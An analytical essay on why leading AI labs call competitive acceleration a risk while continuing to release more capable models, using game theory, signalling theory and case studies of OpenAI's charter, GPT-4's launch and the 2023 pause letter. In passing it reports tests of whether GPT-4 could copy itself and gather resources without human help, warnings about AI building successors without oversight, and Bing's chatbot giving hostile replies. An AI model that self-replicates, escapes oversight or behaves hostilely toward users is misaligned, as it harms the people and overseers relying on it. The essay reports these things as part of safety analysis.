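# Why AI developers call competitive acceleration a risk and keep racing

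## The contradiction and five explanations for it

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Since 2018, several leading developers have warned in charters, safety policies, technical reports and open letters that competition between them makes AI more dangerous. They have also kept releasing more capable systems, sometimes very soon after the warning.

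On 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. It also warned that AI might be approaching the ability to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Five days later the company launched Claude Fable 5, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported. Anthropic wrote that the model's capabilities "exceed those of any model we've ever made generally available".

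Anthropic called for a pause mechanism, which is not a promise to pause alone, so the launch did not break its word. The launch still raises the questions of why a company that thinks the race is dangerous would stay in it, and how outsiders should interpret its warning.

### Two ways a race can do harm

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time. The voluntary safety commitments that seven companies signed at the White House in July 2023 applied to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", as quoted in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). The frontier advances as models improve, so a company that stops improving its models falls behind once its rivals pass it. Race dynamics are the resulting pressure on each developer to move faster, or spend less on safety, because rivals may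 get ahead. Acceleration is an increase in the speed of AI progress across the whole field, which one developer's release can cause by giving the others something to catch up with.

Warnings about racing mix two worries, corner-cutting and lost time. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which Askell, Brundage and Hadfield wrote when all three were at OpenAI, explains how corner-cutting spreads. Safety testing takes time and money that a company could have put into speed. If one company trims its testing, its expected place in the race improves and everyone else's gets worse, which gives the others a reason to trim as well. This can go on until even the winner gains little from winning. Drug makers also gain from being early to market, but they don't generally compete by cutting safety in this way. Askell and colleagues thought the most plausible reason was that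 regulation, liability and market forces already make established industries pay for unsafe products. They also conceded that their argument needs at least a moderate advantage to being first, which may not exist, since latecomers can use the leader's research.

Even if every developer ran every test, a faster field would leave governments, security teams and safety researchers fewer months between one level of capability and the next. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, raised this concern in the summer of 2026 when he said that developers might have to slow down to allow "enough time for society to harden". That September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). By pacing he meant deliberately limiting how fast capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up, without stopping altogether.

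A remedy for corner-cutting may not address lost time. Anthropic tested Fable 5 internally and externally before the launch, and added safeguards that pass certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. These steps are evidence against corner-cutting, but a rival that wants to match Fable 5 has the same reason to hurry with or without the safeguards. Similarly, Askell and colleagues say a company cooperates if it keeps up an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, which it can do while competing as hard as possible on research. Somebody worried about lost time would say that the same company was racing.

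### Two games between two labs

A very small model shows how companies that all dislike a race may still stay in it. Two labs, A and B, each choose to restrain themselves or to race, without knowing what the other will choose. The payoffs represent everything a lab cares about, including money and safety. If both restrain themselves, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 1. A lab that restrains itself while the other races gets 0. Suppose that a lab that races while the other restrains itself gets 4. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

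| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraining. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining. Racing is better for A either way (game theorists say it dominates), and B can reason the same way. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both labs race and get 1 each when both could have had 3 by restraining.

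Now suppose the payoff from racing alone is only 2, perhaps because the lab fears that a rushed system would harm the lab as well as others.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A still does better to race if B races. But if B restrains, A now does better to restrain too, because it gets 3 instead of 2. Both labs restraining and both labs racing are stable outcomes, meaning that neither lab gains by changing course alone. This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or a trust dilemma.

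Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B showing restraint. In the prisoner's dilemma, restraint is worth 3*p* to A on average, and racing is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 1. Racing is better by 1 whatever *p* is. Perfect inspection of B's data centres would not change A's choice, because A would gain by racing even if it were certain of B's restraint. In the assurance game, restraint is again worth 3*p*, but racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1, so restraint is better whenever *p* is above one half. A lab that is 40% confident of its rival's restraint should race, and one that is 60% confident should hold back, so information about rivals can determine the choice.

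Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that states racing towards superintelligence are in an assurance game, because even the winner would risk war and losing control of its own system. They add that the wider the gap between the payoffs for joint restraint and joint racing, the less confident a state needs to be that its rival will hold back. Their example values joint restraint at 10. Replacing the 3 in the second table with 10 lowers the threshold from one half to one ninth, so even quite unreliable verification would be enough. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a model. However, both works are mainly about rivalry between states, and the argument does not automatically apply to companies. A company can lose a market without any threat to its country's survival, so its managers may value getting ahead of a restrained rival at much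 closer to 4 than to 2.

If the game is a prisoner's dilemma, somebody has to change the payoffs. A penalty of more than 1 on any lab that races would make restraint the better choice whatever the rival did. A conditional commitment, meaning a promise to hold back if rivals do the same, can work too. If A can bind itself to match B's choice, B is left choosing between 3 and 1, and restrains. The difficulty lies in the binding, since once B has held back, A would rather take the 4. Repeated play supplies some of it, because a lab that cheats today can expect retaliation tomorrow, and Askell and colleagues note that a repeated prisoner's dilemma can come to resemble a stag hunt. They also point out that very rapid progress pushes the other way: one early lead may leave no later round in which to retaliate. (Later models replace the four fixed payoffs with rates of progress and of disaster.)

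Speakers rarely make clear in public which game they have in mind. In July 2026, Axios called the labs' position a classic prisoner's dilemma, reasoning that everyone may be safer slowing down together but anyone who slows alone risks defeat. Both tables fit those conditions and differ only in what a lab would do if it knew its rivals had stopped.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Nobody outside a lab can look up its payoffs, so people infer them from what the lab says and does. Cheap talk is a statement that costs the speaker nothing and that the speaker would make whether or not it was true. A costly signal is an act expensive enough that a party without the claimed intention would not perform it. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, in a 2023 brief for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sorted the costs into four kinds:

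- Tying hands: a public commitment that is embarrassing to break.
- Sunk costs: money spent at the start, for instance on facilities for testing models.
- Instalment costs: a price that falls due later, such as continuing verification.
- Reducible costs: an outlay that the sender may partly recover, such as investment in models that people can interpret.

A safety pledge is a form of tying hands, and it holds only while breaking it would hurt the lab more than keeping it. In the first table, a lab gains 1 by cheating on a restrained rival, so a loss of reputation worth 2 would deter it. If the prize grows until racing alone is worth 12, cheating gains 9 and the same loss no longer deters it. Patell and Guest (2026) call this the power shift problem in *Demonstrating Restraint*, a study of how the United States might reassure other countries about powerful AI. They also describe a type shift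 problem, in which the people who made the promise may leave or come to want something else. Neither problem is specific to governments, so a lab's pledge can be sincere when made and still be poor evidence of its conduct five years later.

Anthropic's decision to delay a training run is harder to classify. In November 2026 Amodei disclosed that the company had put off pretraining its next model (the long first stage of training) by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. He wrote that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead, which is a real sacrifice. But *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) discusses fakeability, or how easily someone can send a signal without performing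 the act behind it, and outsiders can't easily check when a training run would otherwise have begun. The disclosure also came less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut, when the company had new shareholders to impress. The reported delay is still better evidence than an essay alone would be, and confirmation from an outside evaluator would strengthen it.

### Five explanations

Staff at the labs have themselves described a **collective action problem**, where all would be better off if all held back, but each does better by not holding back. "Pacing the Frontier", a statement signed by lab employees in July 2026, describes "intense competitive pressure" that no lab could escape alone. Askell and colleagues define the problem by what each party expects the others to do, so their definition covers both the prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game in which trust is too low. If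 this explanation is right, a lab would speed up when a competitor closes in and slow down when its lead is comfortable. It would also ask for rules that bind everyone and accept them when they come. In an assurance game, it would also slow down once it could verify that others had.

**Commitment failure** means dropping or weakening a promise once keeping it becomes burdensome, because nothing enforces it. If this explanation is right, a company will pledge firmly while the danger is remote, soften the wording when the promise starts to constrain it, and face few consequences. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) compares several systems of AI governance, including the European Union's AI Act, and rates the labs' voluntary commitments as failing on four of six criteria. It also argues that when one lab weakens its standards, the others face market incentives to follow. Commitment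 failure then combines with the collective action problem, because competition makes the promise harder to keep and weak enforcement lets the company abandon it.

On the **signalling** account, developers issue warnings to impress recruits, regulators, customers or investors. If so, the warnings should cluster around hiring drives, hearings and share sales, change emphasis with the audience, and have little effect on release dates. The business site Quartz wrote that an essay of warning by Amodei in January 2026 read partly as a positioning statement, and an analysis published by Fudan University in Shanghai described an "AI safety narrative" that strengthens Anthropic's place in the market. Amodei is open about part of this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that many recruits chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies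 they turned down why. A warning can be useful to the company and still be true, so showing who benefits is not enough to establish this explanation. That would take evidence that the warnings changed with the audience while the risk stayed the same.

The **external harm** explanation applies even to a company with no rivals. Suppose that a release would earn a company 10 and has a one-in-a-hundred chance of causing damage worth 5,000. The expected damage is 50, so the release does more harm than good on average unless it brings other people benefits worth more than 40. But a company worth 500 can lose no more than 500, so its own expected loss is 5 and it profits on average by releasing. Askell and colleagues note that a company may underweight catastrophes that exceed its ability to pay. Labs in this position might not welcome a joint slowdown, as they would in a collective action problem,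 because they benefit from the existing arrangement and other people bear the losses. If this explanation is right, companies will try to prevent failures that bring lawsuits or drive away customers, take less care over other failures, and resist laws that would make them pay for the damage. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, list corporate indifference separately from race dynamics among the conditions that make AI risks worse.

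The last explanation is **sincere belief** that taking part lowers the total risk. Amodei assumes that several actors can build powerful AI and that the danger depends on how they do it. On his account, a careful company can publish its safety methods, attract staff who value them and so push competitors to copy it, which Anthropic calls a race to the top. The world is then safer than if the company did not exist. Amodei grants that this works better from the front of the field, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". His case therefore holds only if the corner-cutting that Anthropic prevents elsewhere outweighs the time that everybody loses because of its presence. A lab that believed this should give up revenue for safety when no rule requires it, share its methods with competitors, back laws that bind itself, and say what would change its mind. (Amodei writes that Anthropic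 would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible.) A sincere belief can still be wrong, and this one is easier to hold because it allows a company to keep its revenue.

These predictions overlap a good deal.

| What the lab does | Explanations that predict it | Explanations it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Releases a stronger model soon after a warning | All five | None |
| Calls for rules that bind every lab | Collective action problem; sincere belief; signalling, if the rules have little chance of passing | External harm |
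| Weakens a pledge as a rival catches up | Collective action problem; commitment failure; sincere belief, if influence depends on staying at the front | None clearly |
| Keeps up its speed when far ahead | External harm; signalling | Collective action problem |
| Gives up revenue or a lead when no audience is watching | Sincere belief | Signalling; external harm |

A release soon after a warning is the most striking item in the table but the least informative. The five days between Anthropic's warning and its release in June 2026 fit all five explanations, and several could be true at once. Askell and colleagues describe a company that considers its own system worse than no system, but releases it because a rival's would be worse still. Such a company is caught in a collective action problem and also sincerely believes that it is reducing harm. Telling the explanations apart requires cases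 in which a rival falls behind, a binding rule takes effect, or a promise becomes harder to keep.

A company is also made up of people with different views and jobs. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs, including senior executives, had signed "Pacing the Frontier" by the day after its publication. Many of them presumably have no say over release dates. A researcher can warn of the risks, a product manager can release a model and a finance director can raise money, each acting consistently, while the company as a whole appears to contradict itself. However, the line between staff and management is unclear, since Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the petition's wording. This explanation also doesn't account for Altman or Amodei personally, who have given warnings and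 also run the companies that release the models.

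## OpenAI's 2018 charter and the release of GPT-4

OpenAI published its charter in April 2018, when it was a non-profit laboratory with almost nothing to sell. The charter is a short list of principles for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI said it was worried that the late stages of development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions".

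In the charter, OpenAI then promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before it did, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI's critics later called this promise the stop-and-assist commitment.

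The clause would ease competitive pressure by taking OpenAI out of the race. A leader with a close rival has a reason to cut back on testing. If the rival withdraws and lends the leader its researchers and computers, the leader can give up some of its lead to work on safety. OpenAI did not make the commitment conditional on getting anything in return. However, the clause covers only OpenAI. If OpenAI joined one competitor while two others kept going, the leader would have more resources but much the same reason to hurry.

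In the charter, OpenAI also explained why it was in the race. To influence how AGI affects society, it wrote, it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because advocating for good policy and safety would not be enough. This is an early form of the belief that taking part lowers the risk, and its date is evidence that the belief was sincere. OpenAI had no product revenue to protect in 2018, so it did not invent the argument to excuse an existing business. But it did expect to need a lot of money, and a laboratory at the cutting edge can probably raise money more easily than a policy institute can.

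### Who decides that the moment has come

Nearly every term in the clause needs a judge, and OpenAI did not appoint one.

The charter gave no test for whether a project is "value-aligned" or "safety-conscious". Some filter makes sense, since few people would want OpenAI to hand its computers to a reckless competitor. But this one would let OpenAI reject almost any rival, and a lab's staff are unlikely to be neutral judges of another lab's values. The word "project" is also vague. It would presumably cover a rival company but might not cover a government laboratory.

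AGI has a definition, but it does not settle close cases. Most economically valuable work could mean most occupations, most tasks or most of the wages that people earn. A system that beats people at nearly all office work and cannot lay a brick might pass on one count and fail on another. (OpenAI's later safety framework ties safeguards to narrower capabilities, which are easier to test.)

The suggested probability looks more exact, but whether the clause applies also depends on whether OpenAI expects the rival to build AGI first. Suppose OpenAI gives a rival a 55% chance of building it within two years and gives itself 40%. The rival is past the threshold and ahead, so the clause applies. If OpenAI instead gives itself 60%, it can carry on, even though the rival is just as close as before. The clause therefore has little force when two labs are level, which is probably when each is most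 tempted to cut corners.

OpenAI would have to make both estimates itself. It can inspect its own unreleased models but not a rival's, and the rival may exaggerate its progress to investors or hide it from competitors. Even a sound estimate above 50 percent would not strictly oblige OpenAI to act, because the charter gives that figure only as an example of a possible trigger.

If OpenAI did decide to act, it would need the rival's consent, and perhaps a government's. Competition law exists to prevent agreements like this, in which one leading company stops competing with another. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*, reported that the three companies had been working together on safety for several weeks. Even that much looser arrangement raised antitrust concerns.

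By default, then, the judge is OpenAI's own leadership, so its independence matters. OpenAI has two boards, one for the non-profit OpenAI Foundation and one for the company that the foundation controls. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review from October 2026, nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sat on the company's board. One of the other two, the safety researcher Paul Christiano, had joined the previous month. The nine who sat on both boards would have to decide whether a company they also direct, one of the largest in its market, should stop competing.

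OpenAI took more care over an AGI trigger when a partner's money depended on it. For years its partnership with Microsoft included a clause that would end Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. In October 2025 the two companies announced that a panel of independent experts would verify any declaration of AGI, a check the charter's trigger has never had. Willison (2026), a software developer who traced the clause through OpenAI's announcements, concluded that it appeared to have ended on 27 April 2026.

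### The clause since 2018

OpenAI has not announced that it was acting on the clause, and there is no public sign that a rival has asked it to.

The clause's legal status has changed. Before OpenAI restructured in 2025, its for-profit arm had a duty to put the charter's principles ahead of "any obligation to generate a profit", according to company terms quoted by Not For Private Gain, a group critical of the restructuring. The California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), which set the conditions for the change, requires the new company to publish the charter, which is a weaker requirement than following it. But the agreement also gives the new company the same mission as the non-profit, and lets the non-profit appoint and remove the company's directors. In a later comparison, Not For Private Gain appears to count the stop-and-assist commitment among those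 that survived.

On 26 April 2026, Altman set out five new principles in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026): democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. None of them includes a promise to stop competing. In the nearest passage, Altman predicts that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before it goes further. Under this wording, OpenAI would pause for a while alongside the others and keep its place, rather than give way to whoever was ahead, as it would under the charter. This is closer to the joint restraint of an assurance game and may be more realistic, but Altman did not say what would trigger a pause.

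index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* called the new position on rivals "a 180-degree shift". This is too strong, because OpenAI did not withdraw the charter and still had the clause on its website in June 2026. The same month, however, OpenAI (2026) described its work as guided by the five new principles. Altman had also promised to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", and the post that contains this promise does not explain what has become of stop-and-assist.

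Altman has since speculated about more drastic outcomes. According to 新智元's *奥特曼曝出SI三大终局！最强AI只剩一家，否则熔掉全世界GPU* (2026), a Chinese technology report from October, he described one possible endgame in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google merge into a single company. Such a merger would apply stop-and-assist across the industry. In another endgame, the first company to achieve recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that does a growing share of the work of building its successors, uses the profits to melt everyone else's chips. Altman described these as possibilities and did not commit OpenAI to either.

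This only partly fits commitment failure, because OpenAI's promise was so loose that OpenAI could keep it for eight years without giving anything up. The company then emphasized other principles, at a time when AGI seemed much closer than it had in 2018.

### A forecast of GPT-4's effect on the race

The charter's promise applies only if a rival comes close to building AGI. With GPT-4, OpenAI was ahead, and it could act on the same worry about racing by changing its own release.

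OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 with a system card, a document that describes a model's risks and the developer's safeguards. The card is also part of OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Its section on acceleration includes the stop-and-assist clause in a footnote. In that section, OpenAI wrote that it was particularly concerned about racing leading to lower safety standards, the spread of bad norms and "accelerated AI timelines", which it together called "acceleration risk". The term covers more than faster progress, since it includes both the worry about corner-cutting (lower standards and bad norms) and the worry about lost time (shorter timelines).

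To estimate the risk, OpenAI recruited forecasters who had scored well in forecasting competitions. It asked them how changes to the launch, such as when the model was released, how it was publicised and how it was sold, would affect concrete indicators of acceleration.

| Choice | What the forecasters predicted | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Delaying by a further six months would reduce acceleration | Released GPT-4 in March 2023 |
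| Publicity | A quieter launch than GPT-3's would reduce acceleration | Announced the model with exam scores, including a bar exam result in the top 10% |
| Commercialization | OpenAI reported no specific result | Sold access to ChatGPT subscribers and opened a waiting list for developers |

OpenAI said it had learned from recent launches that quiet publicity may do little when a product offers something new and easy to use. This partly explains why it did not rely on quiet publicity, but OpenAI gave no reason for not waiting another six months.

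The forecast is hard to assess because the card omits the number of forecasters, their probabilities, the indicators and the size of any effect. A delay that slowed the field by a week and one that slowed it by a year would both count as reducing acceleration. The card also omits the date of the exercise, which matters because the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 changed the situation the forecasters had to judge. OpenAI called its approach "still experimental" and said it was working on more reliable estimates.

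The forecasters predicted one effect of waiting but did not advise OpenAI to wait, at least in anything OpenAI published. A delay would also have kept a useful product from people for six months, and OpenAI might reasonably have thought this outweighed a small reduction in racing. It did not make that argument in the system card, so readers can see that OpenAI considered a delay but not how it decided.

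In a separate evaluation of international stability, OpenAI found that GPT-4 would most likely affect other countries by raising demand there for competing products. It listed several conditions that could speed up AI development, including government innovation policies, informal alliances between states, the transfer of know-how between scientists, and existing export control agreements. On this account, a release can accelerate the field even if competitors learn nothing technical from it, because customers who have seen GPT-4 want something like it, which gives foreign developers a market to build for.

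The GPT-4 Technical Report leaves out the model's size, its hardware, the computing power used in training, the training method and how OpenAI built the dataset. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI had predicted that "safety and security concerns" would lead it to publish less. In 2023 it gave two reasons for withholding these details, "the competitive landscape" and the safety implications of large models. The secrecy may have slowed imitators, which is what someone worried about acceleration would want. It also protected OpenAI's lead, so it is weak evidence of which motive was stronger.

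### Six months or eight

OpenAI wrote that acceleration risk was one reason it had spent months on safety work before launching GPT-4. The separately published *GPT-4 System Card* lists six months of this work, while the version of the card in the technical report lists eight.

The dates match neither six months nor eight exactly. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI had been working on the model and its deployment plan since early that month, a little over seven months before the release on 14 March 2023. The total is eight if one counts August and March as whole months. According to a footnote in the six-month version, some safety work had begun even earlier, such as tests of the model before it was finished. OpenAI did not explain the change, but the eight-month version has no such footnote, so the new total may include that earlier work.

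Not all of this period was restraint. At its start, GPT-4 had finished only the long first stage of training. OpenAI then used human feedback to make the model more helpful as well as safer, work that any developer would have had to do before selling it. OpenAI called acceleration only "one of the reasons" for the wait, so nobody outside the company can tell whether that worry added months, weeks or no time at all.

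OpenAI did substantial safety work on GPT-4. More than 50 outside experts helped test the model. By OpenAI's measurements, GPT-4 complied with requests for forbidden content 82% less often than GPT-3.5 did. On one standard set of prompts, OpenAI found that GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5.

OpenAI released GPT-4 before completing a test of whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, ran the test and found that the versions it tried could not do so effectively. But it had no access to the final version, which had improvements relevant to some of the earlier versions' weaknesses, and it could not fine-tune the model, meaning train it further for the task. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement would require both testing the final version and fine-tuning. It could have spent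 some of the extra six months on that work. The omission did no harm, because GPT-4 turned out to be far too weak to escape anyone's control.

### ChatGPT, Bing and Google's alarm

On 30 November 2022, while GPT-4 was still in testing, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot that ran on a model from the older GPT-3.5 series. The Atlantic's *OpenAI Is in Trouble* reports that the launch caught Google off guard and led it to declare a "code red". Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. A day later Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, opened a preview of a new version of Bing, its search engine, with a built-in chatbot. Microsoft confirmed in March that the chatbot had been running on GPT-4 since the preview opened, before OpenAI officially launched the model.

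Some members of the public were using a version of GPT-4 through Microsoft's Bing chatbot five weeks before OpenAI launched the model. Counting from early August, outsiders waited about six months to use it. The Bing release also showed that a developer has limited control over acceleration when it times its own launch, because a partner may have a different timetable. Microsoft was trying to win search users from Google, which gave it a reason to move early. Within days, testers had drawn hostile and erratic replies from the chatbot, and Microsoft limited the length of conversations.

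Google opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March 2023, one week after GPT-4's launch and a day before an open letter called for a pause in training more powerful systems. Google had announced Bard six weeks earlier, so it cannot have been a response to GPT-4's launch. ChatGPT had already started the race, so it is difficult to say how much GPT-4 added to it. This also weakens the case for delaying GPT-4 further, because rivals would have kept working through the summer whether or not OpenAI released it.

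ChatGPT's effect is a problem for any policy that covers only the most capable model. It alarmed Google even though it ran on a weaker model than GPT-4, which OpenAI was studying for acceleration risk. It was free and easy to use, and it became hugely popular with little promotion. OpenAI's remark about quiet launches and easily accessible new capabilities fits ChatGPT well, though the GPT-4 system card does not name it. OpenAI published no acceleration forecast for ChatGPT, the launch with the clearest effect on a competitor.

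Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the generative AI boom might have come later without the rivalry between the two companies. OpenAI later came under pressure too. After Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, The Atlantic reported that Altman had declared his own "code red" to improve ChatGPT.

### Why OpenAI went ahead

If OpenAI was caught in a collective action problem, it should have slowed down when its lead was comfortable. Its published lead was large in March 2023, when it reported that GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. The best language model from another developer scored 70.7%, about the same as GPT-3.5. On a set of programming problems, GPT-4 scored 67.0% and the best model from another developer scored 26.2%. OpenAI had reached this level by the previous August, so it had more room to wait than most developers ever have.

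OpenAI did use some of that room, which is evidence that the worry had at least a little influence. The lead may also have felt smaller from inside the company, because OpenAI could see only what Google had published and knew that a much richer competitor was now in a hurry. Still, OpenAI seems to have had a choice, since it released the model far ahead of its known rivals and after experts had told it that a delay would reduce racing.

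The harm from acceleration also fell mostly on others. OpenAI would have borne nearly all the losses from a six-month delay, in revenue, attention and data from users. The benefit of a slower race would have gone to everybody, and no customer could have sued OpenAI over shorter timelines. A company in that position will tend to wait too little even if its concern is sincere. The safety testing is a partial exception. Filtering out offensive or criminal advice protects a company's reputation, but OpenAI also had GPT-4 tested for the ability to copy itself, which few customers in 2023 were asking about.

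The published forecast is harder to explain as a signal meant to impress. OpenAI didn't have to reveal that its forecasters expected a later launch to reduce acceleration, and doing so gave critics an argument they wouldn't otherwise have had. The disclosure was candid, and a developer that never asked how timing would affect acceleration would have looked better. But OpenAI left out the numbers, so outsiders couldn't judge whether the expected harm was large enough to justify waiting.

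### The case for gradual deployment

OpenAI had answered the worry differently in February 2023, a few weeks before releasing GPT-4. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* argued that releasing a series of increasingly powerful systems is safer than developing them in private and releasing a very powerful one at the end.

OpenAI argued that a developer cannot foresee every problem by planning in a closed laboratory, because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong. Releasing weaker systems, it said, exposes mistakes while their consequences are still fairly small, and the developer can use what it learns on the next system. This reduces the number of situations in which people have only "one shot to get it right". Releases also give the public and governments time to understand the technology, adapt the economy and write rules. OpenAI added that wider access would spread power and bring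 more people into research, and that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models.

The argument for gradual release is strong against the usual alternative, secrecy. Had OpenAI kept GPT-4 private and gone on to train several successors, the public's first encounter with such systems would have been a much larger shock. In March 2023, OpenAI had a narrower choice, between releasing GPT-4 then and waiting until, say, September. If it had also released every later model six months late, the steps between models would have been just as small. OpenAI would have had to slow its training as well as its releases, since otherwise the gap between its private and public models would have grown. The delay would also have required rivals not to release comparable models first.

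The disagreement is over whether an early release brings forward people's experience of a new kind of system by more months than it brings forward the dangerous systems that come later. The difference between the two is the preparation time that society gains or loses. Releasing GPT-4 in March instead of September brought that experience forward by six months at most. If the release also brought later systems forward by two months, society gained at most four months of preparation, and if it brought them forward by nine, society lost at least three.

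ChatGPT had already introduced millions of people to the technology, so the true value of *w* was probably below six. But OpenAI's main argument is that a month of preparing with a real system to study may be more useful than a month of speculating. The forecasters' prediction is directly relevant to *a*, and if OpenAI had published the size of the predicted effect, others could have tried the calculation.

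Altman still held to the strategy in 2026. In *Our principles*, he recalled that OpenAI had once been nervous about releasing the weights of GPT-2, the numerical settings that make up an earlier and much weaker model. He called the worry misplaced in retrospect, but said it had led the company to discover gradual deployment, which he described as one of the most important things it had worked out. GPT-2 is good evidence that developers can overestimate the harm people will do with a model, but it is weaker evidence about racing, because a release can prompt competitors to speed up even if users do no harm with the model.

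In its 2023 argument, OpenAI wrote that the balance of benefits and harms could shift, and listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the harms that might lead it to change its plans significantly. It also thought that AGI developers would probably need to coordinate a slowdown at critical moments, and that the most advanced might one day agree to limit how fast they increased their computing power. Within weeks, OpenAI published its own forecasters' prediction in the GPT-4 system card. Neither document gives a figure for how much acceleration would be too much.

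## The 2023 pause letter and the founding of xAI

OpenAI had suggested that leading developers might one day limit the growth of their computing power. Within weeks, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks from technology, responded with an open letter dated 22 March. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) quoted OpenAI's passage and added, "We agree. That point is now." Elon Musk, one of the first to sign, had registered his own AI company thirteen days before the letter's date.

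### What the signatories asked for

The signatories called on every AI lab to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Labs could still sell their existing models and train weaker ones. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange a pause quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, subject to outside audit, to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

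The pause letter justified its call by describing an "out-of-control race" among labs to build and release increasingly powerful systems that not even the builders could reliably control. In the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), staff added that they thought the labs would also like a pause but might feel competitive pressure to continue, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve it. This treats the race as an assurance game, in which each lab would rather pause if it could trust the others to do the same. The evidence for that view was thin, because although lab leaders had acknowledged the risks and called for regulation, they might have done the same in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each lab would rather continue even if the others paused.

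Nobody had defined "more powerful than GPT-4" either. The institute suggested using the amount of computing power used in training as a proxy. OpenAI had kept that figure secret for GPT-4, so only OpenAI knew what the threshold would be.

More than 1,100 people had signed the letter by 29 March (Kahn, 2023, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*). They included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, whom the institute had consulted on the text. The count later passed 31,000. Some early names were false because the letter leaked before staff had finished checking signatures. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign.

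### Musk's company and Musk's signature

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 March 2023 | Musk registers X.AI in Nevada |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI launches GPT-4 |
| 22 March 2023 | Date on the letter; Musk's signature is public by 29 March |
| 14 April 2023 | The Nevada filing comes to light |
| 12 July 2023 | Musk announces the company as xAI |
| 22 September 2023 | Six months from the date on the letter |
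| November 2023 | xAI releases its first model, Grok |
| August 2024 | Grok 2 |
| February 2025 | Grok 3 |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 |

Musk sued OpenAI over its move away from non-profit status, and at the trial in 2026 OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked why he had not disclosed his new company when he signed the letter. Musk replied that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" that hundreds of others had signed, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, a running account of the case. That account says he signed shortly before the company was incorporated. However, Fox Business' *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI* dates the filing to 9 March and names Musk as sole director. The company therefore already existed when he signed, which makes his failure to disclose it look worse.

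The timing doesn't show that Musk planned the company and the letter together. Signatories whom the institute hadn't consulted first heard of the letter when they were asked to sign it, so Musk may have known nothing about it on 9 March. But he went ahead with the company after signing. ETCentric's *Elon Musk Announces New Artificial Intelligence Venture X.AI* (2023) reported that by mid-April the company had a handful of staff and 10,000 Nvidia chips, and that Musk was looking for investors and engineers.

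### The labs' replies and releases

On 13 April Altman objected that an early version of the letter had described OpenAI as already training GPT-5, which he said it was not doing and would not do "for some time". He also said that the signatories had left out the safety problems in what OpenAI was building on top of GPT-4. The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023) took this to mean plugins, which connect the model to the internet and other software. In May Altman told a Senate hearing that OpenAI had no plans to train GPT-5 in the next six months.

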